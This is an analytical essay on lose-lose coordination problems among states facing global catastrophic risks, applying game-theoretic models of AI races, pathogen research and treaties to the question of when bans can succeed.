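# Lose-lose coordination problems in global catastrophic risk, and whether bans can escape them

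## What a lose-lose problem is and what a ban is

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being across the world, up to and including human extinction. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change. Writers set different thresholds for how much harm qualifies, though the exact figure matters little. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey of the international rules on such dangers, sets the threshold at the loss of a tenth of the world's population. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) sets its threshold for "devastation" at the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade.

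Some of these risks, like an asteroid impact, come from nature. Others exist only because people do something, such as building a weapon or running an experiment. When the disaster would also harm the people creating the risk, it is natural to ask why they do not stop.

In a lose-lose coordination problem, every state is worse off than it would be under some joint arrangement that the states could make but don't. A state can grow richer every year and still be in such a problem, because the comparison is with that arrangement and not with the state's own past. The comparison also includes risk, so the loss may be a small chance of ruin that every state faces and would rather avoid.

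Many contests between states are not lose-lose problems, because one side wins. Bostrom mentions the inventions that carried European ships and armies across the oceans. They were a catastrophe for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but the Europeans gained from them and had no reason to seek a joint arrangement. The term doesn't fit an activity that benefits everyone either, such as breeding better wheat, since stopping it would leave everyone worse off. Bostrom also excludes bad luck. A physics experiment might destroy the planet even though every government would have approved it after full and honest discussion. That would be a misjudgement, but better coordination would not have prevented it.

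### Three games in a rowboat

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for anyone.

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, uses one story about two men in a rowboat to explain three games. The cooperative act in the story is rowing. Between states it would be restraint, which means not building, testing or releasing the dangerous thing.

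In the easiest version, each man has his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. If one man sits idle, the other will still row to get his dinner. If one man rows, the other prefers to row too, so that they get home faster. Skyrms calls this Prisoner's Delight. It has the structure of a harmony game, in which restraint is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

If the men instead sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so each wants to row if the other rows and to rest if the other rests. This is a stag hunt, a game in which restraint is best if the other side is restrained, and going ahead is best if it is not. It is also called an assurance game or a trust dilemma. The name stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Skyrms credits the boat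 example to David Hume. The game has two equilibria, both men rowing and both resting, and the men may settle into either.

In the third game, the men have both pairs of oars again, but no dinner awaits them and they are very tired. Both would rather reach the far shore than camp for the night, but each prefers not to row whatever the other does, so they camp. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the choice is between going ahead with something and holding back, each side in a prisoner's dilemma does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both hold back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues in 1950 while working on military strategy at the Rand Corporation. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by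 confessing.

These differences determine what a ban would have to do. In a stag hunt, neither side gains by defecting while the other is restrained, so a ban has to assure each side that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is still tempted to defect after signing, so a ban has to penalize breaches or reduce the gain from them. In a harmony game, a ban has almost nothing to do, since each side would stop without one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) relies on this distinction to argue that a race to superintelligence (an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains) is a trust dilemma, so cooperation makes sense even for a purely self-interested state.

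### If nobody gains, why does nobody stop?

Four answers recur in the literature: fear of rivals, free riding, vested interests, and disagreement about the risk. They do not exclude one another.

Fear of rivals has the most historical precedent. Ladish notes in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction* that physicists built the atomic bomb because they feared Nazi Germany would build it first, and that many of them went on to work on the hydrogen bomb because they feared a rival state. He says the Soviet Union built its large biological weapons programme because its leaders feared the United States might have one, although as far as he knows the American programme was much smaller.

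Bostrom gives a cleaner version as a thought experiment. Suppose wartime calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead. The same pressure can also affect how states go ahead. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, links intense security competition to deploying new systems early, before their users have worked through the period when errors are most likely.

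A race driven by fear can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and an observer who sees only the race cannot tell which.

A free rider enjoys a protection that others pay for, and need not act out of fear. If some states spend money to make a pandemic less likely, every other state is safer too, and nobody can exclude it from the benefit. Each state therefore has a reason to leave the expense to others. With very many parties, a tiny private gain may be enough to cause disaster. Bostrom imagines an action that saves whoever takes it some share of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's people take it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many.

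Both of these explanations treat a state as one person. But a state contains ministries, companies, laboratories and professions, and some of them may gain from an activity that is bad for the country as a whole. A vested interest is a group that gains from an activity while most of the risk falls on others. Ladish lists profit and prestige among the motives that apply even without a rival, and he doubts that anyone has heard of a risk analyst who became famous for preventing a dangerous technology. Scientists, like firms, can be a vested interest. The virologists in The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argued vehemently for the importance of their own field. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties; the disputed research makes pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to counter.) The virologists' stake in the work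 does not show that they were wrong about its value, but it does mean that people who advise states can gain from an activity even when no state does.

The remaining possibility is that the parties do not agree that they are losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, stress that states act on the harm they expect from a disaster, whatever the true harm may be. A government that sees almost no danger will consider the activity beneficial and think that a halt would help its competitors. Sepasspour and Tee (2024) state this obstacle in their title, *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem*.

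Disagreement does further damage when anyone can act alone. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance that at least one scientist takes a controversial step rises substantially when scientists decide separately instead of together. Suppose twenty laboratories consider the same dangerous experiment, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. No laboratory has to be malicious or unusually careless for this to happen, because the most optimistic one decides for all the others.

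### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Humanity has survived many lose-lose problems. Bostrom gave the best-known formulation of the worry that it might not survive some future discovery. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

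Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably detect and stop individuals or small groups who prepare a forbidden act. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

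Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce, and he attributes this difficulty to luck. In the imagined world, the immediate danger would come from individuals, but states would still have a coordination problem, because one country that failed to police its territory could put the rest at risk.

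He calls the hypothesis an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His general remedies are very effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He concedes that he says almost nothing about their dangers, which are plainly large for worldwide surveillance. He has modest hopes for prohibition. He thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours holding back particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. He thinks even a delay can help if protective technologies arrive in the meantime.

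### Instruments and targets

A ban is a binding prohibition. It can be a treaty, a national statute or a condition of public funding. A treaty binds the states that join it. No world government can compel them, so a treaty's success depends heavily on whether it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to join and obey without being compelled. It also depends heavily on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is obeying.

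Courts and police can enforce a national statute, but mostly only within the country's borders. Ladish notes that most countries have such laws against private citizens building weapons of mass destruction. A funding condition is narrower, because it only stops the government from paying for a certain kind of work. A laboratory with private or foreign money may be free to continue.

A moratorium is a halt that its supporters intend to be temporary or conditional. A binding moratorium is a ban with an end date or end condition. Those who ignore a voluntary moratorium face disapproval and perhaps nothing else, so it is not a ban. Ladish's example of such restraint through professional culture is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed how to keep recombinant DNA work (joining DNA from different organisms) from creating dangerous new organisms.

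Any of these instruments can target use, possession or research. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological agents in war. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, covers development, production and stockpiling. The target affects how easily others can detect a breach. An attack leaves victims, and a stockpile occupies a building that an inspector could in principle enter. Research may be harder to detect because it can leave little physical evidence beyond files and a few flasks.

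Some proposals would nonetheless restrict research itself. A Geneva Paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) recommends a "pandemic test-ban treaty", on the grounds that publicly identifying a sequenced virus as capable of causing a pandemic would allow more than a thousand people to assemble it. Other proposals concern mirror life, hypothetical self-replicating organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses.

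One reason research is the hardest target for a ban is that nobody can unlearn a result. A state can dismantle a warhead, but as Bostrom writes, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He imagines a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard sees the danger and wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the knowledge. Suppose the American government then bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Physics departments close, and the dismissed students and professors speculate about the secret until some of them work it out. One tells a friend to impress him, or publishes it in protest. Spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it even without them.

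The other reason is that the same work may serve good ends. An experiment that shows how a virus spreads could help a vaccine designer or a weapon maker. The biological and chemical weapons conventions therefore prohibit work for non-peaceful purposes. This allows medical research but requires inspectors to judge intentions. Rhodes and Kemp regard the biological convention's lack of any verification regime as a significant weakness because the facilities, equipment and materials are also dual-use.

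Despite these difficulties, a restriction on research, unlike one on possession or use, can take effect before the dangerous knowledge exists. At that stage the work may also require rare skills and equipment, in which case a ban would need to bind only a few people.

### Three tests of success

A ban can succeed or fail at three separate things: being adopted despite opposition, being obeyed by the parties, and changing what would otherwise have happened.

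Whether a ban was adopted despite opposition matters because states easily give up what they never wanted. In a harmony game, every government may sign a ban and comply with it, yet the ban will have achieved nothing. High compliance is therefore weak evidence by itself that a ban worked. A ban that some parties break may still have delayed a dangerous technology by years or kept many actors from getting it, which could be quite valuable if Bostrom's argument about gaining time is right.

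The effect of a ban is the hardest of these to establish, because doing so requires estimating what would have happened without the ban. Only nine states possess nuclear weapons. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation, and Ladish considers the Non-Proliferation Treaty more successful than many had believed possible. They may well be right, but that depends on how many states would have built a bomb without the treaty, which nobody can observe. When a technology does not yet exist, even compliance is hard to judge, because a state that cannot build it complies with the ban whether or not it intends to.

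## Models of two rival states

The same states, considering the same dangerous activity, can be in a harmony game, a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much each side gains or loses. A numerical example shows how small a change can turn one game into another, and how much trust or punishment a ban would then need.

### A worked example

Suppose each of two states can run a research programme that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every state would lose 100 units of value. Each programme therefore creates an expected loss of 1 for each state, whether or not that state runs it. If both states run programmes, the combined risk is 1.99 per cent, rounded here to 2, so each state expects to lose 2.

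A state that researches gains a benefit b, which might be knowledge, money or military strength. A state that abstains while its rival researches suffers an extra loss d, because it falls behind. A state's expected payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival abstains | Rival researches |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 0 | −1 − d |
| State researches | b − 1 | b − 2 |

If its rival abstains, a state does better by researching only when b is greater than 1. If the rival researches, the state already bears the risk from the rival's programme, and its own programme adds another expected loss of 1 but avoids the loss d. The state then does better by researching when b + d is greater than 1. Both states prefer joint abstention to joint research if b is less than 2.

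Four pairs of values give four different situations. The numbers are the payoffs to one state, and its rival faces the same ones.

| Values | Both abstain | Researches alone | Abstains alone | Both research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5, d = 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | Harmony game |
| b = 0.5, d = 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | Stag hunt |
| b = 1.5, d = 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
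| b = 2.5, d = 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Not lose-lose |

In the harmony game, researching lowers a state's payoff by 0.5 whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, a state should abstain if it expects its rival to abstain (0 is better than −0.5), but should research if it expects its rival to research (−1.5 is better than −2). If the rival abstains with probability p, abstaining is worth −2(1 − p) and researching is worth −0.5p − 1.5(1 − p). These are equal when p is one half, so a state should abstain if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to abstain as not.

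In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by 0.5 if it researches, whatever its rival does, so both research and end up at −0.5. If neither had researched, both would have had 0. With b = 2.5, both states research and each gains 0.5, so a ban would leave both worse off. A third state with no programme would still lose 2. It would have good reason to object, but it could not argue that a ban would serve the researchers' own interests.

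The loss from falling behind never produces a prisoner's dilemma in this example. It can turn a harmony game into a stag hunt, but a state wants to research while its rival abstains only if the benefit is above 1. People who call a race a prisoner's dilemma often point to how terrible it would be to lose. That explains why a state would not stop alone, but it doesn't show whether the state would cheat on a rival that had really stopped.

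### What a ban would have to change

In the harmony game, a domestic law is enough. If the research continues anyway, the government has misjudged the risk or has failed to control a vested interest.

In the stag hunt, a state that passed the same law alone would see its payoff fall from −1.5 to −2 for as long as its rival kept researching. But a rival that could see the law working would do better by stopping too, since it would get −0.5 from researching and 0 from abstaining. One state's restraint can therefore lead others to stop if they can see it and believe it. An agreement between the two states has to raise each side's confidence that the other will abstain above one half, which it can do without punishments.

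In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that unilaterally holds back lowers its own payoff from −0.5 to −1 and raises its rival's to 0.5. To remove the temptation to cheat, the ban needs an expected penalty (the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the sanction) above 0.5. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the sanction has to exceed 2, which is more than the entire benefit of the research.

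In general, joint abstention is stable only if the expected penalty exceeds b − 1. If a state also loses by falling behind, a penalty just above that threshold does not guarantee abstention. With b = 1.5, d = 1 and an expected penalty of 0.6, a state no longer gains by researching against a rival that abstains, but it still prefers to research if its rival does. The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the two states still need to trust each other. Abstention is the better choice whatever the rival does only if the expected penalty exceeds b + d − 1, which here is 1.5. Somebody also has to pay for the inspectors and impose the sanction, which becomes harder as more states take part.

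### Racing by cutting corners

Most recent formal work on dangerous races between states has been about AI. Roussel and colleagues credit Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016) with the first formal model of an AI race. In that model, every team tries to build a powerful AI and can choose how careful to be, but not whether to stop.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

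In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, it would have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for no gain. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). For two teams with e and µ both equal to 1, this gives a safety level of one half and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the two teams are half as hostile (e = 1/2), the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams and e back at 1, it is 80 per cent.

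In this model, knowing more about capabilities makes disaster more likely. Suppose two teams are fully hostile and µ is 2, so that skill counts for more. If neither team knows any capabilities, they take no risk. If each knows its own, the chance of disaster is one third, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. If each knows both, the chance is five twelfths, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will take risks to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. Their result on information is a problem for arms control, because inspectors who check what a rival is doing may also reveal how far it has got.

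*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to the question of when a rule is worth having. It simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies are doing well. A developer who ignores precautions works faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race where carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, everyone does better by being careless if the chance of a setback is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers learn to be safe without regulation. Between the two figures, all would be better off if all were safe, but they drift into carelessness. Regulating unsafe behaviour helps only in this range. This matches the worked example, in which a binding agreement is unnecessary at one extreme and harmful at the other.

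*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a baseline or an accelerated pace. AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of hurrying, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

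Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they therefore study how fast and how carelessly states will build AI, and their results apply to a ban only by analogy.

### The race as a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* does allow states to refrain from racing altogether. People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and care most about their own survival. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing a bad bet even for the leading state.

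If superintelligence could defeat any army, including one with nuclear weapons, a rival would have reason to attack the data centres before it was built. Once built, it would threaten the state that made it as much as anyone if control were lost. If the builders kept control, a few people would hold overwhelming power over their own country, which conflicts with the aim of defending liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state which trusted its rival to hold back would want to hold back too. In the terms of the worked example, they claim that b is less than 1.

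They also show how a state that believes all this might still go ahead. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards any Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, as equally disastrous. Building is then the safer choice. But if a verifiable agreement could bring the 20 per cent below 10, restraint would be safer.

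In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, the printed table gives the 2 to the side that cooperates, which would make it a harmony game. The text describes a stag hunt, so the 2 must belong to the defector.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will. This threshold is much lower than the one half in the worked example because joint restraint is so much better than a race. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

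That inference is sound if the payoffs are roughly right. But a decisive military advantage also makes winning more attractive, and the paper deliberately takes no position on how likely loss of control is. A government that put the risk of losing control at one in a thousand, and thought it could deter an attack, might prefer a lone victory to mutual restraint. Its b would then be above 1, and better verification would help only by catching cheats.

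*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk of doom must be for mutual restraint to be stable. If neither side builds, each gets 0. A side that builds alone gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D to doom with probability q. It would rather not build if qD is greater than (1 − q)W, that is, if q exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The loss from being beaten does not affect the threshold, just as d could not create a prisoner's dilemma in the worked example.

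The essay replies to, among others, the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that AI has no equivalent of nuclear deterrence. A state can build a nuclear weapon without using it, but those who fear AI most think that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, and a rival that had not built one would have nothing to retaliate with. The point about retaliation seems right, and it gives a state a strong reason to fear a rival's secret project and therefore to demand good verification. But it does not show that the state would want a secret project of its own, because in this model the risk of losing control of the machine deters states from building it.

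### Four variables and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues try to determine exactly how bad a catastrophe has to be before pausing becomes rational. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, which the paper states openly enough for a reader to test.

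Two states each choose to race or to pause, and the outcome depends on four variables. The capability gap is one state's lead over the other. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can override capability. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a rival's win, but here C has no upper limit.

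A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes no such risk and can still win, but its slower pace makes winning less likely.

If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. If one races instead, its chance of coming first rises to 82 per cent. After allowing for the 15 per cent risk, its chance of a safe win is about 69.5 per cent, a gain of 19.5 percentage points. However, the chance of a catastrophe also rises, from zero to about 12.3 per cent. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if C is less than 19.5 divided by 12.3, or about 1.6.

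If the rival is already racing, a state has a 42.5 per cent chance of a safe win if it races too and an 18.2 per cent chance if it pauses. Pausing therefore reduces its chance of a safe win by about 24 percentage points, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent to 12.3 per cent. Pausing is the better choice if C exceeds about 8.9.

Between equal rivals, a race is the only stable outcome when C is below 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in Trust, a stag hunt. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

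A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader pauses because its lead is large enough to allow it, but the laggard races because it sees no other chance of winning. The laggard would also pause if C were above roughly 3.6. A leader's restraint can therefore invite a challenge if the rival is not frightened enough.

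The thresholds shift when the assumptions change. The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas to equal rivals:

| Assumptions | A joint pause is stable if C exceeds | Pausing is best even against a racer if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Lower risk from racing (5%) | 2.9 | 5.2 |

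None of these numbers is very high. Anyone who thinks human extinction is more than ten times as bad as winning a geopolitical contest is good would pause in every row, even if the rival kept racing. If the model is right, states that race must either see the danger as much smaller or think about it differently. Roussel and colleagues take the first view, and argue from expert statements, polls and government summits that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023 and that a stable moratorium may be closer than most people assume.

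### A disaster too large to deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a draft paper first posted in December 2025, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that making the catastrophe larger does not slow the race, and only widens the range of cases in which states act against their own interests.

Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI. The leader, which deploys first, pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gains its value V. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. In the harshest version, the follower gets none of V. If π is the probability that the system is safe, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D.

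The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it drops out when the player compares the two payoffs. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Let π be 90 per cent, I be 9 and D be 100. A player wants to be first once V exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected payoff, after accounting for the risk, only when V exceeds about 21. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. At V = 15, for example, the leader expects to lose 5.5 and the follower expects to lose 10, so each rushes to lead. If D is 1,000 instead, the leader expects to lose 95.5 and the follower 100. The advantage of leading is still 4.5, but the suicide region now stretches from 10 to about 121.

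On Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive. A more destructive war makes striking less attractive without changing the payoff from waiting. In the AGI race, a state that waits cannot count on surviving.

Greater fear of catastrophe can even make players deploy sooner, if each trusts its own system more than its rival's. Suppose each player thinks its own system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 per cent. Each then believes that going first protects the world. With D at 50, a player would deploy once V reached 4.4 instead of 10. With D at 100, it would deploy a system of no economic value at all to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

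Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One proposed remedy is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to equal 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, to align private incentives with the interests of both players, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the loser about 34 per cent of the value would be enough to eliminate the suicide region, and an equal split would remove any reason to be first. The model does not specify who would enforce the split against the owner of a superintelligence.

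### Does one state's restraint lower the risk?

Roussel and colleagues and Tan both model two self-interested rivals and a disaster that would strike both. Their conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about what happens when one state holds back while its rival goes ahead. Roussel and colleagues assume that this lowers the chance of catastrophe, because the state that holds back may still win and would then win safely, while Tan assumes that it has no effect on that chance.

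The model of Roussel and colleagues produces Tan's result if we assume that a state that pauses can never beat a state that races. Against a racing rival, joining the race is then worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth −0.15C, where C is the harm from the catastrophe. Because the 0.15C term is the same in both, no value of C, however high, would make a state pause alone, and the model no longer contains Safe Harmony.

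Trust still matters, because if both states are pausing, neither wants to break away as long as C exceeds about 2.3. Concluding that the size of the disaster is irrelevant also requires assuming, as Tan does, that the rival will deploy whatever happens. Tan contrasts this approach with that of Abraham and colleagues, who study the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan studies a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default.

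In the worked example so far, each programme has added its own 1 per cent risk. Suppose instead that the risk is 2 per cent if anyone researches at all, and a second programme adds nothing. With b = 0.5 and d = 0, the harmony game becomes a stag hunt. A state that researches now gets −1.5 whatever its rival does, while a state that abstains gets 0 if its rival also abstains and −2 if its rival researches. A state should abstain if it thinks the probability that its rival will abstain is at least one quarter. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, a probability of one fortieth is enough. A larger disaster therefore still favours restraint, unless the state is certain its rival will go ahead.

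Which assumption fits depends on the technology. Two laboratories working on dangerous pathogens could each leak, so closing one removes some of the risk even if the other stays open. A technology whose first success decides the outcome is closer to Tan's case. For a complete ban on superintelligence, the assumption of Roussel and colleagues looks too generous, because a state that has stopped building it cannot be the first to succeed. What they call a pause is closer to slow, careful development.

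Tan's assumption is also too strong in one respect. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises with its lead over the runner-up, so a state that drops out relieves the pressure on the one that remains. In Tan's own formula, the probability that the system is safe grows with the time spent on safety research, so a state lowers the risk for both if its withdrawal gives its rival more time. Tan accepts a very similar point when discussing verification, saying that if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can stop worrying about being overtaken and wait until deployment is worth the risk. When a state is close to deploying, the same monitoring could cause its rival to rush because it sees that it is about to lose.

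A ban can therefore do more good the earlier both sides can see that neither is close, because the situation is then more like a stag hunt.

### Where the payoffs come from

The payoffs in all of these models are the authors' assumptions. The models can show that states with certain beliefs would race or pause, but not that governments hold those beliefs or that the beliefs are true.

The conclusions of these models depend heavily on the payoffs they assume. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) ranks the outcomes from 1 to 4, gives the best rank to defecting alone, and concludes that the race is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. The ranking already contains that conclusion, but the post gives reasons for it. Overfishing eventually leaves nothing to catch, and polluting states meet again year after year, so cooperation can become more attractive with time, while an AI race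 may have only one decisive round. The post also concedes that if racing makes a state likely to lose control of what it builds, defecting alone is not really the best outcome and the game moves towards a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from that premise, and its conclusion follows just as directly.

More elaborate mathematics does not remove the difficulty. The 15 per cent risk in the paper by Roussel and colleagues rests on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median forecast for extinction is usually nearer 5 per cent. The paper acknowledges that such studies face significant uncertainty, and there are no past superintelligences to check the forecasts against. C is even harder to estimate. It is the number of geopolitical victories a government would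 give up to avoid the end of its country, and officials in the same government might give very different answers.

The models also assume that both sides know how large the danger is. Suppose one government in the worked example believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. It will put the expected harm from its own programme at 0.4 and expect to gain 0.1 by researching alone. It will therefore defect, even though its rival correctly sees the situation as a harmony game. A treaty could do little about this, but shared evidence about the risk might help considerably.

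Finally, the models leave out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and give the example of an American government that may sacrifice the country's long-term interest because its party has to win an election every four years. The benefit b may also go to a vested interest, whose share of the expected damage is far smaller than the 1 that the whole country bears.

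## Models of treaties: membership, inspection and enforcement

A ban on a dangerous activity may need the consent of dozens of states, most of which can assume that their own choice makes little difference. Economists call a lower risk of global catastrophe a global public good, because every country shares the benefit and none uses it up. Such a good can be easier or harder to supply, depending on how countries' efforts combine.

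### Sums, best efforts and weakest links

With greenhouse gases, only the total matters, so a tonne cut in Denmark counts as much as one cut in China. With a new antibiotic, the best effort matters, because one successful laboratory can supply the world and failed ones add nothing. Screening orders for custom-made DNA depends on the weakest link, because a terrorist refused everywhere else can buy in the one country that does not check.

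A ban on research that could start a pandemic is usually a weakest-link case, because one holdout can undo it. This is clearest when the danger comes from knowledge. If nine of ten laboratories stop work and the tenth publishes the recipe for a pandemic virus, the nine closures achieve almost nothing. But even an incomplete ban is worth having against accidental leaks, because each closure removes part of that risk.

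The distinction also changes each state's incentives. When efforts add up, a state outside the treaty can enjoy the protection that others provide. It can't do this under a weakest-link ban, because continuing the banned activity destroys the protection. Among identical states, such a ban is therefore a stag hunt, in which the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust that the others will comply.

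The trust required rises quickly with the number of states. Suppose, as in one version of the earlier example, that everyone loses 2 if anyone researches, and a state gains 0.5 from its own research. A state should then abstain if it sees at least a one in four chance that all the others will. With nine rivals who decide independently, it has to think each is at least 86 per cent likely to abstain. With 189 rivals, the figure is above 99 per cent.

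States differ, and one that gains 3 from the research would continue even if all the others stopped. A payment of slightly more than 1 would persuade it to stop. Since each of the others would gain 1.5 from a complete ban, any one of them could pay it alone and still come out ahead. But other states would then have a reason to pose as holdouts.

### Why treaties stay small

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett produced the standard model of treaties for problems where the outcome depends on total effort. He asked how much a self-enforcing treaty could achieve. A treaty in his model is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. Members choose the efforts that are best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

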